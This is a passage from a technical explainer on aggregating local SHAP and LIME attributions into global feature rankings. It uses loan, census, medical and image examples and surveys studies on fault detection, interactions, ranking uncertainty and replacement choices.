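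1. Rank the features. The developer averages the absolute SHAP attributions over the 1,000 loans. The number of phone calls about the loan comes first, with 0.28, and income comes second, with 0.05.
2. Notice the implausible one. A loan officer would expect income to matter far more than phone calls.
3. Inspect the attributions case by case. The developer plots each borrower as a dot, with the number of calls along the bottom and the attribution up the side. The 200 borrowers with three or more calls each have an attribution of −0.70, and the other 800 have +0.175. Of those 200 borrowers, 180 failed to repay.
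4. Look for the cause. The call log shows that staff phone people who have missed payments. The column therefore records the outcome that the model is supposed to predict, a fault called *label leakage*.
5. Correct it. The developer removes the column and retrains the model.
6. Test again. Accuracy falls to 84%, and income now ranks first.

The fall in accuracy is no reason to restore the column, because the old model could never have been 96% accurate in use. New applicants have had no calls about a loan they do not yet have, so that model would have rated nearly all of them as good risks.

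The chart raised the suspicion because its score of 0.28 was evidence that predictions moved with the number of calls, but only the call log showed that this was a fault. If every call had come before the loan decision, the feature might have been legitimate, and the chart would have looked the same.

A developer can confirm that the model depends on a feature by changing that feature in the input. Here, setting the calls to zero for the 200 borrowers should change their predictions from default to repayment. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) built two scores from such tests in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*. To measure *necessity*, they change one feature, hold the others fixed, and count how often the model's yes-or-no output changes. To measure *sufficiency*, they copy a feature's value from a reference case into cases with the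 opposite output, and count how often those cases switch to the reference's output.

Researchers applied necessity and sufficiency scores to models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. In some cases, a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked above others ranked lower on necessity or sufficiency. This doesn't prove the attributions wrong, since a feature can lower a prediction from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer from yes to no. The two scores also treat features as independent, so like LIME and SHAP, they can depend on impossible combinations of feature values.

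The developer needs information from outside the model to find out whether the dependence is an error. An unsuitable type of model can cause such an error even when the data are sound. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear model to it. When they made the true relationship moderately curved, the linear model began to use irrelevant features. A developer who saw those features in a ranking could search the data for a mistake and never find one.

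A plausible ranking can also hide a fault. If the lender's model had learned that a higher income makes people less likely to repay, income would still rank high and the loan officer would be satisfied. *φ-Table* proposes fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs, using only the features with the largest mean absolute attributions, and printing each coefficient and a measure of its uncertainty beside the feature's rank. A negative coefficient for income would make the fault easy to notice. A feature that raises predictions at both extremes may get a coefficient of zero, so the table also reports how closely the linear model matches the black box. The experiments apply the table to datasets but do not test whether it helps developers find more faults.

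### Monitoring a model after release

A model that passes every test can still fail later if the incoming data change. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a model deployed in a hospital and identify which features were making its performance worse over time. SHAP can divide the model's loss among its features, as SAGE does, but for each case separately. A positive attribution then means the feature made the prediction less accurate, and a developer can follow each feature's attributions from week to week.

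Suppose the model predicts how long a procedure will take, and one ward starts recording patients' weight in pounds when the model's input should be in kilograms. The overall error rises, so the staff can tell that something is wrong but not where. The loss attribution for weight also rises, so they can trace the problem to that column. The ordinary mean absolute attribution for weight might rise too, but it would also rise if weight had become more useful to the model.

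Like any loss-based score, this method requires true outcomes. A hospital has them on the same day, but a lender may wait years for them. The evidence comes from a demonstration on one hospital's model, so it doesn't show how often the method catches faults or raises false alarms.

### Do people notice the fault?

The lender example depends on someone looking at the chart and becoming suspicious. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how often data scientists do this. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built those problems into a task using 1994 US census data. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

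Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then answered questions about the data and the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a *generalized additive model*, which can be read directly because it adds up one curve per feature. All eleven had a global bar chart, a plot for each feature, and explanations of single predictions, so the study tested averages and single explanations together.

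| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but considered for use today | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Too few wrong predictions to show how to improve the model | 8 |

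The first problem is a leaked label, like the lender's phone calls. Kaur and colleagues replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. Suppose the data covers 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are high earners, and 300 people are really 38, including 100 high earners. The replacement sets 250 ages to 38. About ten of those were already 38, so it adds about 240 high earners to that age and raises their share of the people listed as 38 from 33% to 63%.

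A bar chart is little help here, because age would be expected to rank near the top in a model of income. The fault appears in the plot for age, as a spike at 38. Seven of the eleven participants failed to notice the problem, even though they had that plot and a question about age and income. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

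The researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests as noticing, which is a generous standard. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, where nobody asks about the right feature. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The counts combine both tools and come from only eleven people, so they can't give a success rate for SHAP.

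Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This comes close to directly testing whether people notice an implausible ranking. Those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Few people in any group voiced suspicion, and only about a third of all respondents gave the model a neutral or low rating for deployment.

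Only 1.9% of respondents accurately described what the scores on the global chart represented, and 48% did not understand them at all. The survey showed fixed images, so respondents could not explore the data as a developer would. Respondents with more machine learning experience tended to give lower deployment ratings.

### Four rankings of the same model

Because a single ranking can look like a complete answer, Okeson and colleagues investigated whether seeing several rankings would make developers think harder. Seven of their ten developers took part in a second interview of about an hour, also in the summer of 2020. Four examined a model that predicted income, and three, who regularly worked with medical data, examined a model that predicted the risk of death.

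Each developer first saw the usual ranking of features by mean absolute attribution, along with plots of each feature's attributions. They said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions while also seeing rankings by range, by typical range, and by how often a feature was in the top three.

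Five of the seven developers looked for features whose position changed from one ranking to another. One noticed that capital gains ranked high by mean absolute attribution but lower by frequency in the top three, and thought outliers explained the difference. Another examined diastolic blood pressure because of the frequency ranking and found patients with readings below 20. This developer thought such values were hardly realistic and must be missing or mistyped, and also wanted to check the white blood cell counts because of the range ranking. The notebooks were static pages, so nobody could test these suspicions by correcting the data and retraining the model.

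The extra rankings also made some developers less certain. Most had described the model in terms of a few top features when they had only one ranking. After seeing four, one developer no longer knew which to trust, and another felt less sure how important each feature was. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect, and some doubt would probably be healthy, given the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found. However, three developers became more confident about features that ranked high in all four.

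The most common complaint was about time. One developer said that people in industry are often so busy that they might not look at the other rankings. Okeson and colleagues reply that the participants had used the new charts for less than an hour and might get faster with practice.

Seven experienced users and two datasets are too few to show how developers in general would respond. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the later discoveries may have come from looking at the same model a second time. The researchers chose this order to watch people use the standard chart before showing them the alternatives.

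The second notebook also listed possible uses for each ranking, and participants generally followed these suggestions. Plots of every feature, including blood pressure, were available from the start, so the new rankings mainly changed where people looked. There were no planted faults, so there was no way to calculate what share of faults people found.

### Controlled tests on image models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used image classifiers to test whether explanations reveal planted faults. The tests concerned single explanations rather than averages, because an explanation for an image classifier is usually a heat map showing which parts of one picture affected the prediction.

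In one test, researchers trained a model to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model then sorted animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted the background, using a similarity scale on which identical images score 1. LIME scored 0.88 and Kernel SHAP 0.78 on the more lenient of two versions of this comparison, and both scored just under 0.6 on the stricter one.

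The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the heat maps for those images with maps from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would struggle to identify a mislabelled image from its explanation.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate models that classify dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). The participants saw heat maps from three methods other than LIME and SHAP. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on image backgrounds, which was not a firm rejection. People rejected a model trained on wrong labels more decisively, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.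 The researchers caution that people might rely more on explanations in a subject they know less well than dogs.

In these tests the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who doesn't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a giveaway. They called a model faulty if adding the giveaway to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class.

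Heat maps from a faulty model highlighted the tag when an image contained it. Heat maps from sound models also highlighted the tag to some extent, even though those models ignored it, so a developer could mistake a sound model for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The researchers also compared sound and faulty models on images without a giveaway and concluded that the heat maps would not alert a developer to the fault. For the tag, three of the four methods produced fairly different maps for the two models, but a developer with only the faulty model would have nothing to compare its maps with.

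In the study, 200 people then used the same five-point scale to rate models that classify dog breeds. Without a warning about possible giveaways, people gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 when they had no explanation and 3 when they had a heat map. The heat maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median rating for the heat-map group was still 3. The median was 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, a method that tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance.

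This second study didn't test LIME or SHAP, and neither study used averages, so the results apply only indirectly to bar charts. A chart for tabular data has the advantage that every column has a name, so the lender's phone calls appeared at the top even though nobody had suspected them. The false ages are more like the hospital tag, because the chart has a bar for age but none for being exactly 38.

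Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a particular giveaway to explain inputs that contain it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* likewise argues that whether local explanations help people debug a model depends on which cases they examine. An average also depends on which cases go into it. If the lender had used only new applicants as both the explained sample and the background data, the phone-call feature would have scored zero, because none of them would have had any calls.

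## What averaging leaves out

Averaging loses information even when every local explanation is correct and no one is trying to mislead. A bar chart of mean absolute attributions does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output, whom it affects most, how it combines with other features, or how easily its rank could change. The table of local attributions behind the chart still contains much of this information, but a developer has to know what to look for.

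### Features without a single direction

Some features raise some predictions and lower others, with no overall direction. The mean absolute attribution doesn't show this because it drops the signs, and the signed mean doesn't show it either because positive and negative attributions can cancel.

*φ-Table* proves that a feature can rank first in a model and still have no direction. The proof uses a model of this form, with independent features:

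$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\bigl(x_1^2-\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\bigr)+c\,x_2$$

Let $a=9$ and $c=1$, let $x_1$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $x_2$ be −1 or 1. The SHAP score of $x_1$ is then +3 when $x_1$ is −1 or 1 and −6 when it is 0, so its mean absolute attribution is 4. The score of $x_2$ is +1 or −1, so its mean absolute attribution is 1. This ranks $x_1$ first, but the best linear fit to the model's outputs has a coefficient of 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, because increasing $x_1$ lowers the prediction over the lower half of its scale and raises it over the upper half.

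The same thing happens with real data. *φ-Table* explains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict house values in California. The table below gives each feature's mean absolute attribution and its coefficient in a linear model fitted to the forest's outputs. The stability score is close to 1 if the coefficient barely changes when the analyst resamples the cases.

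| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but its interval includes zero and its coefficient is unstable. The forest uses occupancy, but this table doesn't show whether fuller houses raise or lower the predicted value. Across seven real datasets, the share of top-ranked features with an ambiguous direction ranged from 0% to 36%.

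The intervals are too narrow for some purposes because they are computed as if the five features had been fixed in advance. Another sample of cases might have put different features in the table. *φ-Table* acknowledges this limit and leaves a correction to later work.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests how much direction matters inside a language model. It applies SHAP to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into many simpler parts. The experiment removed features in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores and with the global averages. The sentence's own scores were better at predicting both the size and the direction of the effects. When the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence, the averages predicted size about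 as well but were still worse at predicting direction.

### Large effects on a few people

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 50 of them have had a career break. The career-break feature has an attribution of −0.6 for those 50 people and 0 for everyone else, because the baseline applicant has had no break. Its mean absolute attribution is (50 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.03. Loan size moves everyone's prediction by 0.05, up or down, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.05 and it ranks above the career break.

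A career break can lower a person's predicted chance of repayment from 0.9 to 0.3. Loan size can change a decision only for people within 0.05 of the cut-off. The averaged ranking still places loan size above career breaks, although for the 50 people with a career break, the break has twelve times the effect of loan size.

A developer can detect such an effect from the range of a feature's scores, without knowing who is affected. The range is 0.6 for career breaks and 0.1 for loan size. Okeson and colleagues found similar reversals in a model trained on the Adult dataset, the 1994 census data that Kaur and colleagues also used. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution, so a chart of the top five features would have left it out, but it ranked second by range because a few people had extremely high losses.

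Capital gain had the opposite problem. It ranked third by mean absolute attribution, with 0.73, well ahead of weekly working hours, with 0.43. But it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Okeson and colleagues warn against inferring what matters for an individual from a group average, an error statisticians call an ecological fallacy.

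Okeson and colleagues' second model used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. The scores for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only white cell count ranked high by typical range, which ignores the top and bottom 5% of scores. They concluded that white cell count mattered for a larger group of people, while the range for red cell count might come from a few outliers.

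Ignoring outliers is sensible when they are typing errors, but it is risky in an audit, because the people a developer sees as outliers may be a minority group. If 40 applicants rather than 50 had career breaks, all of them would fall in the bottom 5% of scores and the typical range would be exactly zero.

An auditor can average the attributions separately by group to learn who is affected. Suppose half the applicants are women, a tenth of each sex are in their thirties, and the 50 people with career breaks are exactly the women in their thirties. Suppose also that the bank has two equal-sized branches, with 25 of these women at each.

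| Group | People | Career break | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Either branch | 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Women | 500 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| People in their thirties | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Women in their thirties | 50 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Comparing the branches reveals nothing. When women are compared with men, career breaks score slightly higher than loan size for women and zero for men, which an auditor might or might not notice. The full effect appears only in the last row, so separate averages are useful only if the auditor knows which groups to examine and has the data to identify them.

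Checking every group quickly becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible groups. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, propose an algorithm that searches for the group in which a feature's average attribution differs most from its average over the whole dataset. They set limits on the group's size, because otherwise the most extreme group might be a handful of people. Finding the most extreme group is intractable in the worst case, so the algorithm uses an ordinary classification routine for the hard step. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the most extreme group if that routine succeeds.

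They applied the search to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. In a random forest explained with SHAP, the number of prior offences mattered much more for a group made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. For this group, the model was about 1% less accurate and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. When the researchers trained a separate model for the group, the false positive rate fell by 7.5% and accuracy rose by 7%. They also suggested asking whether police treat these men differently, which could distort the record of prior offences.

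A difference in attributions does not establish unfairness, as Chang and colleagues say, because career breaks, for example, might really predict missed payments. In their tests on four datasets, searching combinations of characteristics found larger differences than searching one characteristic at a time in only about half the cases. The comparison used data not used in the search, which matters because a search through thousands of groups will find some that stand out by chance. The search also covers only groups defined by the sensitive features on the auditor's list, so it would not find one branch's customers if the model treated them differently.

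### Features that work together

Separate bars suggest that each feature makes its own contribution. This can be completely wrong, and the chart will look the same either way.

Let $x_1$ be +1 for a salaried applicant and −1 for a self-employed one, and let $x_2$ be +1 for a long loan and −1 for a short one. All four combinations are equally common, and the same applicants serve as the background data. Model A's output is $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, and Model B's is $x_1x_2$.

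| Applicant | Loan | Model A: $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | Model B: $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | Long | 1 | 1 |
| Salaried | Short | 0 | −1 |
| Self-employed | Long | 0 | −1 |
| Self-employed | Short | −1 | 1 |

In model A, each feature has a SHAP value of +0.5 or −0.5. In model B, the average output is still zero when only one feature is known, so whichever feature is added second accounts for the whole output. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each feature half, so the values are again +0.5 or −0.5. Both charts have two bars of 0.5, but a self-employed person who wants a short loan gets the lowest score from model A and the highest from model B.

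*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes several measures that would distinguish these models. Friedman's H-statistic takes the average prediction as two features vary together and measures how much of its variation the features' separate effects don't explain. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. SHAP interaction values split each feature's score into a main effect and its interactions with every other feature. In model B the main effects are zero. Including interactions makes the report longer, since 20 features have 190 pairs and some models combine three or more features at once.

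Another approach is to divide the cases into regions where the features hardly interact, then describe each region separately. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) do this by splitting the data repeatedly, each time choosing the split that minimizes the variation that interactions cause in a feature's local effects. For model B, one split by loan length is enough. Moving from self-employed to salaried raises the score from −1 to 1 among long loans and lowers it from 1 to −1 among short loans, so an average over all loans would be a flat line.

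*Effector* (2024) presents a software package that draws such regional curves and gives each feature a *heterogeneity* score, which measures how much the feature's effects on individual predictions vary around its average curve. A developer could print this score next to the mean absolute attribution as a warning. The score would be high for both features in model B and zero in model A.

### How certain is the ranking?

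An explained sample is usually a small part of the population the model is used on, so the ranking may depend on who is in the sample. Suppose 5% of a large population have had career breaks, with the same scores as before, and an auditor explains the predictions for 100 people chosen at random. On average, five of them will have had a career break, but about 6% of such samples will include nine or more, which is enough to raise the feature's mean to at least 0.054 and put it above loan size. About one auditor in sixteen would therefore report the opposite order by chance alone.

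Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for the approximate number of cases needed to separate two features:

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\bigl(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two average scores, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the individual scores, and $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% error rate. The loan-size scores all have the same absolute value, so their variance is zero. The variance for career breaks is about 0.017, and the averages differ by 0.02, so the auditor needs about 164 people. If the difference were half as large and the variances the same, the auditor would need four times as many. Neighbouring features in the middle of a long chart often have nearly equal average scores, so their order may be due to chance.

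One remedy is to report a range of possible ranks. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) compares every pair of features case by case and keeps only the differences that pass a statistical test, with a correction for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features shown to be more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number shown to be less important. If the tests show that income is more important than nine of the other eleven features and less important than none, its rank is between first and third. The method needs only the table of scores, so an auditor can use it without access to the model.

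Goldwasser and Hooker argue that correcting for every pair of features makes this kind of method too cautious. They instead test the top feature against all the others, then the second against those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The ranks verified before the failure are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They also provide a test for whether the right features are in the top five, whatever their order.

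The experiments applied these tests to local SHAP scores for neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 cases from each dataset and 50 runs per case. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits. For more than a quarter of the applicants in the German credit data, however, the test could not verify even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level. The uncertainty came from the random sampling that SHAP uses to estimate its scores. The theory also covers global averages, but the experiments did not test them.

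Random noise in the local scores doesn't cancel out when a developer averages their absolute values. Suppose a feature's true score is 0 in every case, but random draws make LIME return +0.05 half the time and −0.05 the other half. The mean absolute attribution is 0.05, enough to tie with loan size, however many cases the developer averages. To reduce this error, the developer has to use more altered copies for each explanation rather than explain more applicants.

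The uncertainty of the ranking depends on whether it is meant to describe one model or the world. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty that remains when the model is fixed from the larger uncertainty that includes retraining it. An auditor examining the model a bank uses can treat that model as fixed, but a medical researcher who wants to know which features predict disease needs to account for retraining, because another model trained on similar patients might rank the features differently.

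Analysts usually average the SHAP scores of a fitted model. This average is biased if the researcher wants the scores that the true relationship between features and outcomes would give. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the model's errors carry over into the average and do not shrink fast enough, as the data grow, for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. They add terms that correct for errors in the model and in the estimated SHAP scores. For the mean absolute attribution, they also replace the absolute value, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. Their guarantees apply to large samples.

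### Testing averaged LIME scores on text

Van der Linden and colleagues tested most directly whether averaged LIME scores describe a model. They trained one neural network to judge whether sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive or negative, using a dataset of 3,000 sentences (about 85% accuracy), and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, using a dataset of about 20,000 posts (about 75%). They explained the networks' predictions on test documents with LIME and combined the scores in three ways: LIME's own global score, the average over occurrences, and the score that marks down words spread across many classes.

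They then measured what happened when they removed the top-ranked words. From each document, they took out the word with the highest global rank among those it contained, then the next highest, and so on. After each removal they recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class had fallen. The result for up to $K$ removals is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x^{0})-f(x^{k})\bigr]\Bigr\rangle$$

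where $x^k$ is the document after $k$ removals and the angle brackets mean an average over all documents. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "superb" it gives 0.6, and without "enjoyed" as well it gives 0.5. The falls are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and their average is about 0.23. If the ranking had put "the" and "and" first, the probability might have stayed at 0.9, for a result of 0.

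Removing words in order of LIME's own global score worked only slightly better than removing them at random. The first few removals had no more effect than random ones, so the score was worst at identifying the most important words. The researchers attribute this to the score favouring common words, whose many small attributions add up. Their lists of the top ten words for each newsgroup topic included common words and punctuation marks alongside words that distinguished the topics.

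Both alternatives did better than LIME's score on both tasks. The average over occurrences led slightly for reviews, and the class-based score led by more for newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. With two classes, evidence against "positive" is evidence for "negative", so every explanation gives information about both. With 20 topics, each explanation concerns only the predicted topic, so the average over occurrences understates words that matter for one topic alone.

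The test covers only one network per task, and deleting words produces broken sentences unlike those in the training data. The comparison with random removal accounts for some of that damage, but not necessarily all.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) adapted the 2019 formulas to Anchors, a method that explains a prediction by listing words that are enough to keep the prediction the same. In its average over occurrences, a word's score is the share of its appearances in which it is on such a list. This adaptation is not a new test of averaged LIME scores.

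### Does SHAP average better than LIME?

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, state that SHAP's local explanations, when combined, describe a model reliably but LIME's do not. For the claim about LIME, they cite van der Linden and colleagues, whose experiment tested only LIME and so cannot show that SHAP would have done better.

LIME's global score always ranks features in the same order as the mean absolute attribution, the formula behind SHAP's standard bar chart. The formula failed on text, but other ways of combining the same LIME scores worked better, so this failure does not show that LIME's scores are unsuitable for averaging. SHAP scores for individual words could well have the same problem, with words like "the" and "and" ranking too high because they appear so often. The problem should be much smaller in tabular data, where every applicant has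 an income and an age, so no feature gains much from appearing more often.

Liu and Udell's experiments do not settle the question either. On 25 datasets, they reduced the training data step by step to make the models less accurate, ran 200 trials per dataset on resampled data, and measured how consistent the feature rankings were. For global rankings, they compared SHAP with methods such as regression coefficients but left out LIME, which they classed as local only. SHAP applied to XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, was the most consistent when accuracy was low, but the coefficients of a plain logistic regression were more consistent when accuracy was high.

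In Liu and Udell's comparison, SHAP beat LIME for local rankings with both types of model. They measured the average similarity between rankings from different samples and the share of trials that produced the most common top three. However, both measures assess consistency, so a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get a perfect score on both.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also finds SHAP more stable than LIME, in a fairness test that uses the explanations as its input. It identifies the random sampling of LIME's neighbourhoods as a source of instability. But the more stable method can be less accurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures how well attributions match a model's behaviour, on a scale where random attributions score about 0. LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63 on California housing data, while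 on wine quality data LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29. These scores are for local explanations, averaged over many models of similar accuracy, so they do not test global rankings directly. But they make it hard to argue that LIME's global averages must be worse because its local explanations are worse.

Averaging is easier to justify in theory for SHAP than for LIME. Because of the efficiency property, a SHAP score of 0.1 means the same thing for everyone, while the size of a LIME score varies with the method's settings. With tabular data, one applicant's LIME score for income may also refer to being in the lowest quarter of incomes and another's to being in the highest, and the average combines them.

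But this advantage applies only to the signed mean. If a developer averages absolute values instead, SHAP's scores no longer add up to any difference between predictions, so the bar chart lacks the property that was supposed to justify it. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that the local scores share. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tests local methods on models whose relevant features are known, and finds that both Shapley values and LIME can fail even when features are independent and the calculation is exact. It proposes grouping similar cases into regions and measuring how much the error in each region grows without a given feature.

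SHAP is the safer choice when the ranking must stay the same from one run to the next. None of these studies compares averaged SHAP and averaged LIME scores on the same models. A developer who wants to know which average better describes a particular model would therefore have to test both, for instance by removing features in the order of each ranking and comparing how the predictions change.

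## Why the same decisions can yield different averages

Models A and B, the salary and loan-length examples above, had the same bar chart but treated self-employed applicants differently. Conversely, two models can agree about every real applicant and still get different charts, because an average also depends on how SHAP fills in absent features, which background data it uses, and how the features are encoded.

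### Models that never disagree

Suppose an application form has two yes-or-no features that always have the same value. Half the applicants are (0,0) and half are (1,1). Model $f$ outputs the first feature, model $g$ outputs the second, and model $h$ outputs twice the first minus the second.

| Input | Share of real cases | $f=x_1$ | $g=x_2$ | $h=2x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
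| (1,1) | half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | none | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,1) | none | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The models differ only in the last two rows, which describe applicants who do not exist. SHAP evaluates the models on those rows if it uses *independent replacement*, which fills in absent features from background records without regard to the known ones.

SHAP can explain model $f$'s output for the applicant (1,1) using the real cases as background data. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0.5. When only the first is known, SHAP runs the model on (1,0) and (1,1), and both give 1. When only the second is known, it runs the model on (0,1) and (1,1), and the average is still 0.5. The first feature therefore adds 0.5 whichever feature is revealed first, and the second adds nothing. For the applicant (0,0), the scores are −0.5 and 0, so the mean absolute attributions for $f$ are 0.5 and 0.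 For $g$, the same steps give 0 and 0.5.

*Conditional replacement* fills in only values that fit the known ones. If the first feature is known to be 1, the second must also be 1, so SHAP runs the model only on (1,1) and gets 1. The same happens if only the second feature is known. Whichever feature becomes known first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average over the two orders.

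| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $g$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $h$ | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues used model $f$ to show that conditional replacement can credit a feature the model ignores. Adding $g$ and $h$ shows a drawback of independent replacement, which gives three different charts even though the three models make the same real decisions.

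*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build such models in general. If the features obey an exact relationship, such as $x_2-x_1=0$, a developer can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the model without changing its output on real data. Adding $x_2-x_1$ to $f$ once gives $g$, and subtracting it gives $h$. Adding it 100 times gives a model with mean absolute attributions of 49.5 and 50, although its outputs on real data are still only 0 and 1.

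In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result. With conditional replacement, a small change in a model's real predictions can cause only a small change in the explanation, but with independent replacement there may be no such limit. They warn that this can cause trouble for companies that retrain their models regularly. If two columns are nearly identical, this quarter's model may use one and next quarter's the other, and the top bar of the chart will change even though hardly any customer gets a different decision.

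The effect can occur even when features don't agree perfectly, as real ones rarely do. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The old and new networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The new network's average score for sex was zero with independent replacement, but the two networks' charts were similar with conditional replacement. The researchers lowered the score on purpose, as a company facing an audit might.

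### The case for independent replacement

Datta, Sen and Zick favoured independent replacement because it changes one input without changing the others. Janzing and colleagues later favoured it for the same reason, as did Sundararajan and Najmi.

Learning a feature's value can affect the expected score differently from setting that value. If well-paid applicants tend to live in expensive districts, learning that an applicant is well paid also makes it more likely that she lives in one, and her expected score may rise for both reasons. Entering a higher income on the form does not change her district, so any change in the score comes from income. Independent replacement likewise sets values without changing the other features. Janzing and colleagues note that the developers of SHAP's software for trees have since changed it in line with this view.

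By this reasoning, $f$ and $g$ should have different charts because they use different columns. If a software error sets the second column to zero for everyone, $g$ will reject every applicant, while $f$'s decisions will not change. A developer repairing the system needs to know which column the model uses, but conditional replacement gives the same result for both models.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested the two versions on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features twice, once by each kind of Shapley value. They then set the first ten features in each ranking to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the independent ranking.

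That result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, the independent score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when someone sets the feature to its mean. The test confirms that the scores describe the model's formula, but it is weaker evidence of what would help an applicant, who usually cannot change one fact about herself without changing others.

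There is also a legal argument against conditional replacement. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of decisions based on physical strength, which will always correlate with gender. The paper says the issue in such cases is whether the decision depends on strength or on gender. Conditional replacement would give gender some of the credit either way.

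### The case for conditional replacement

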